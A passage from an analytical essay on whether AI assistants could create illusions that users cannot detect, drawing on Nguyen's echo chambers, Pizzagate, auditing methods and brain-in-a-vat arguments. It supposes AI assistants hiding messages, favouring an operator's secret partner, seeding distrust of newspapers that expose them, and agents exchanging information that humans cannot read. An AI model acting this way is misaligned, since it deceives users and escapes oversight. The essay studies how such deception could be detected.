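Harari's single adviser is the hard case. If an assistant summarises a woman's news, sorts her messages, takes her calls and runs her searches, she may still pay for five newspapers, but she sees all of them through one program. In the calculation above they count as one source, so a 50% chance that someone has compromised the assistant means a 50% chance that she gets a false version of all five.

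*AI as Part of Self* (2026) calls the move from many sources to a single finished answer "epistemic centralization". The paper argues that users may still feel that they understand, because an explanation is always available, while they lose the ability to check where the answer came from. It draws on older research into automation, in which people accepted confident recommendations too readily and checked less themselves, especially under time pressure.

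An AI system could create such an illusion without anyone intending to deceive the user. Marchal and colleagues point out that an assistant designed to help a user concentrate might hide information it classes as too complex, too distressing or irrelevant. If the user's cousin sent a message warning about the assistant, the assistant might file it as junk.

A reader who relies on an AI assistant's summaries could protect herself by comparing a few with the originals, chosen at random because a good distortion wouldn't look suspicious. If the assistant distorts 5% of its summaries, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of including at least one distorted summary. If it distorts only those about a single company, say one summary in 200, the chance falls to about 10%. She also has to get the originals through a route the assistant doesn't control. Even then, she won't discover items the assistant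 left out unless she has a full list of what came in.

Consulting a second assistant from another company is more useful for detecting a private motive than for detecting an error that is common across the industry. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the second assistant would often repeat the first one's unintentional errors. But if the first assistant's operator has a secret deal with a hotel chain, a rival company has no reason to favour the same chain, so the two sets of recommendations would differ.

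An honest assistant might be a better check than most people now have. Marchal and colleagues describe agents that flag errors in political speeches, or read a financial adviser's recommendations and look for conflicts of interest. Both the danger and the benefit arise because the assistant reads far more than its user can. An undetectable illusion would also require the user to hand over nearly everything to the assistant. Someone who lets an assistant run her inbox but still has lunch with her colleagues is much more likely to notice a deception.

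### Illusions that survive contrary evidence

One good source may not break the illusion even if she finds it, though the argument so far has assumed it would. Nguyen explains why by distinguishing epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear outside voices because their network leaves those voices out, often by accident, and they can escape by coming across what they have missed. People in an echo chamber hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them, so the same encounter may strengthen what they already believe.

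It can do so because the group has told her what to expect. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the cult, and that outsiders will deny it and call the members lunatics. When outsiders do that, the leader's prediction comes true. Endre Begby, the philosopher whose analysis Nguyen uses, calls this evidential preemption.

To use invented numbers, suppose a follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader's story is true. She believes outsiders are certain to deny the story if it is true, because the ghosts make them, and 90% likely to deny it if it is false. Each denial then multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1/0.9, so the first denial she hears raises the probability from 50% to about 53%. Her arithmetic is correct, but what the leader taught her about outsiders is wrong.

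Even a physical check can fail in this way. Members of an online forum believed that a child trafficking ring operated from a pizza restaurant in Washington. One of them, Edgar Welch, went in with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. According to the argument, people in an illusion cannot make such a check, but Welch made one and accepted the result. The rest of the forum's members decided that he was a paid actor and took his visit as further proof of the conspiracy.

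An echo chamber can therefore exist even if the fourth and fifth premises are false. Its members may have access to every newspaper in the country and read several of them. Nguyen uses this point to answer studies which found that most people see news from across the political spectrum. Those studies are evidence against bubbles, but they don't show whether people trust what they see.

An assistant could encourage the same distrust. It might occasionally mention that newspapers attack AI because they are losing readers to it, so that if a newspaper exposed the assistant's bias, the user would already have a reason to distrust the report. None of the steering experiments described earlier tested this. Nguyen's account is philosophical and builds on a study of American conservative talk radio from well before chatbots. Whether a machine could build an echo chamber around one person is an open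 question.

Nguyen thinks people inside an echo chamber are unlikely to detect it. A teenager raised in one may seek out new sources and investigate them carefully, but she will judge them by the beliefs her family taught her. To get out, she would have to set those beliefs aside and start again with some trust in everyone.

Derek Black did something like this. His father was a neo-Nazi, and as a teenager he became a star of white nationalist radio. At college, when almost everybody else shunned him, a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black came to trust Stevenson, and over several years he abandoned the movement. He had heard the arguments against his views long before, but he had lacked an outsider he trusted. This is one reason to take Harari's worry about intimacy seriously. A person whose closest confidant is a chatbot may have less room for a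 friend like Stevenson, although a well-designed chatbot could conceivably play that part.

### Undetectable by one person, by most people or by anyone

An illusion that one person cannot detect is quite possible, and the example of the single assistant shows how it might work. Hiding an illusion from everybody is much harder. Suppose each resident of a town of 10,000 has only a one in a thousand chance of discovering the truth, independently of the others. On average, ten of them would discover it, and the chance that nobody would is less than one in 10,000.

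Independence matters here as much as it did for the five sources. If all the residents use the same assistant, they may all miss the same thing. The ten who find out must also convince the rest, who have noticed nothing wrong and may read about the problem only through the assistant. An illusion that fools most people can therefore last long after some have detected it.

An illusion that fooled everyone would have to fool the people who run it. Anyone who deliberately hides a fact has to know it, as do the employees who wrote the instructions, and some of them may talk. A universal illusion would therefore almost have to arise by accident, or through an AI system that pursued a goal its developers had not discovered.

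*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an accidental process called epistemic erosion. No single use of AI destroys shared knowledge, but many uses together produce more material than anyone can verify, until people give up trying to separate true from false. This would be a serious loss, but people would notice it, because those who have given up on finding the truth know that they don't have it.

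Marchal and colleagues describe a scenario that comes closer to an undetectable illusion. People might come to depend on AI agents in fields that no human expert can follow any longer, while the agents exchange information in forms that people cannot read. Everyone could miss an error in such a field, at least until a drug failed or a bridge fell. This scenario is more limited than an illusion covering all of humanity, but it is easier to take seriously because it doesn't require anyone to fake the everyday world.

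### What could count as evidence

A perfect illusion would look exactly like no illusion. A person would be equally likely to see any given thing in either case, so by Bayes' theorem nothing she sees can make the illusion more or less probable. A lack of evidence also leaves the probability unchanged, so it is a mistake to say that it shows how good the illusion is.

Suspicion can go wrong in other ways. Harari and his co-authors took their title from *The Matrix*, in which a red pill reveals reality and a blue one preserves the illusion. The New Atlantis objects that it is hard to know which pill is which, since a person who rejects the common view hasn't necessarily found the truth. Nguyen describes climate change deniers who dismiss thousands of scientists because they believe the findings all come from a single source. These deniers apply the common-cause argument to people who really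 did work independently. Using the argument fairly requires some sign that the sources are connected, such as a shared owner, a shared model or the same unusual error.

Imperfect illusions leave evidence. In the experiments on feeds and chatbots, the researchers knew what they had changed, so they could count how many participants missed it. But because the researchers always know about the illusion, such experiments can't show that there are illusions that nobody can detect. Historical cases have the same limit, because historians can study only the deceptions that somebody exposed.

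Auditors could estimate how many distortions they are missing by planting some of their own. Suppose they insert 100 into a news service, and a second team that doesn't know where they are finds 60 of them, along with 30 that the auditors didn't plant. If the team also finds 60% of real distortions, there are about 50 real ones (30 divided by 0.6), so it has missed about 20. The estimate will be too low if real distortions are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely when somebody has tried to hide them.

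Philosophers have long argued over a more extreme case, in which a person is a brain in a vat and a computer supplies all her experiences. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, David Chalmers sets out the worry that if she cannot rule this out, she apparently doesn't know that she is sitting at a desk, or even that she has a body. Two well-known replies try to remove the worry, but neither helps someone whose feed is misleading.

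Hilary Putnam replies that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right kind of causal connection with it, so a brain that has never had contact with a real vat cannot think that it is in one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, the argument applies to brains that have always been in vats, by pure chance, with no scientist or machine deceiving them. But a woman who reads false news about a hospital learned the word "hospital" from real ones, so her false belief is about a real hospital.

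Chalmers argues that a brain in a vat is mostly right about its world, because what it calls tables and trees exist there in another form. The blog post *Matrix Metaphysics* (2004) quotes his qualification that this holds "at least if it has always been in the vat". People with misleading feeds grew up among actual tables and trees, and their false beliefs are about that world. If a feed convinces a man that his city has flooded when the streets are dry, he is wrong, and unlike the brain in the vat, he can go outside and check.
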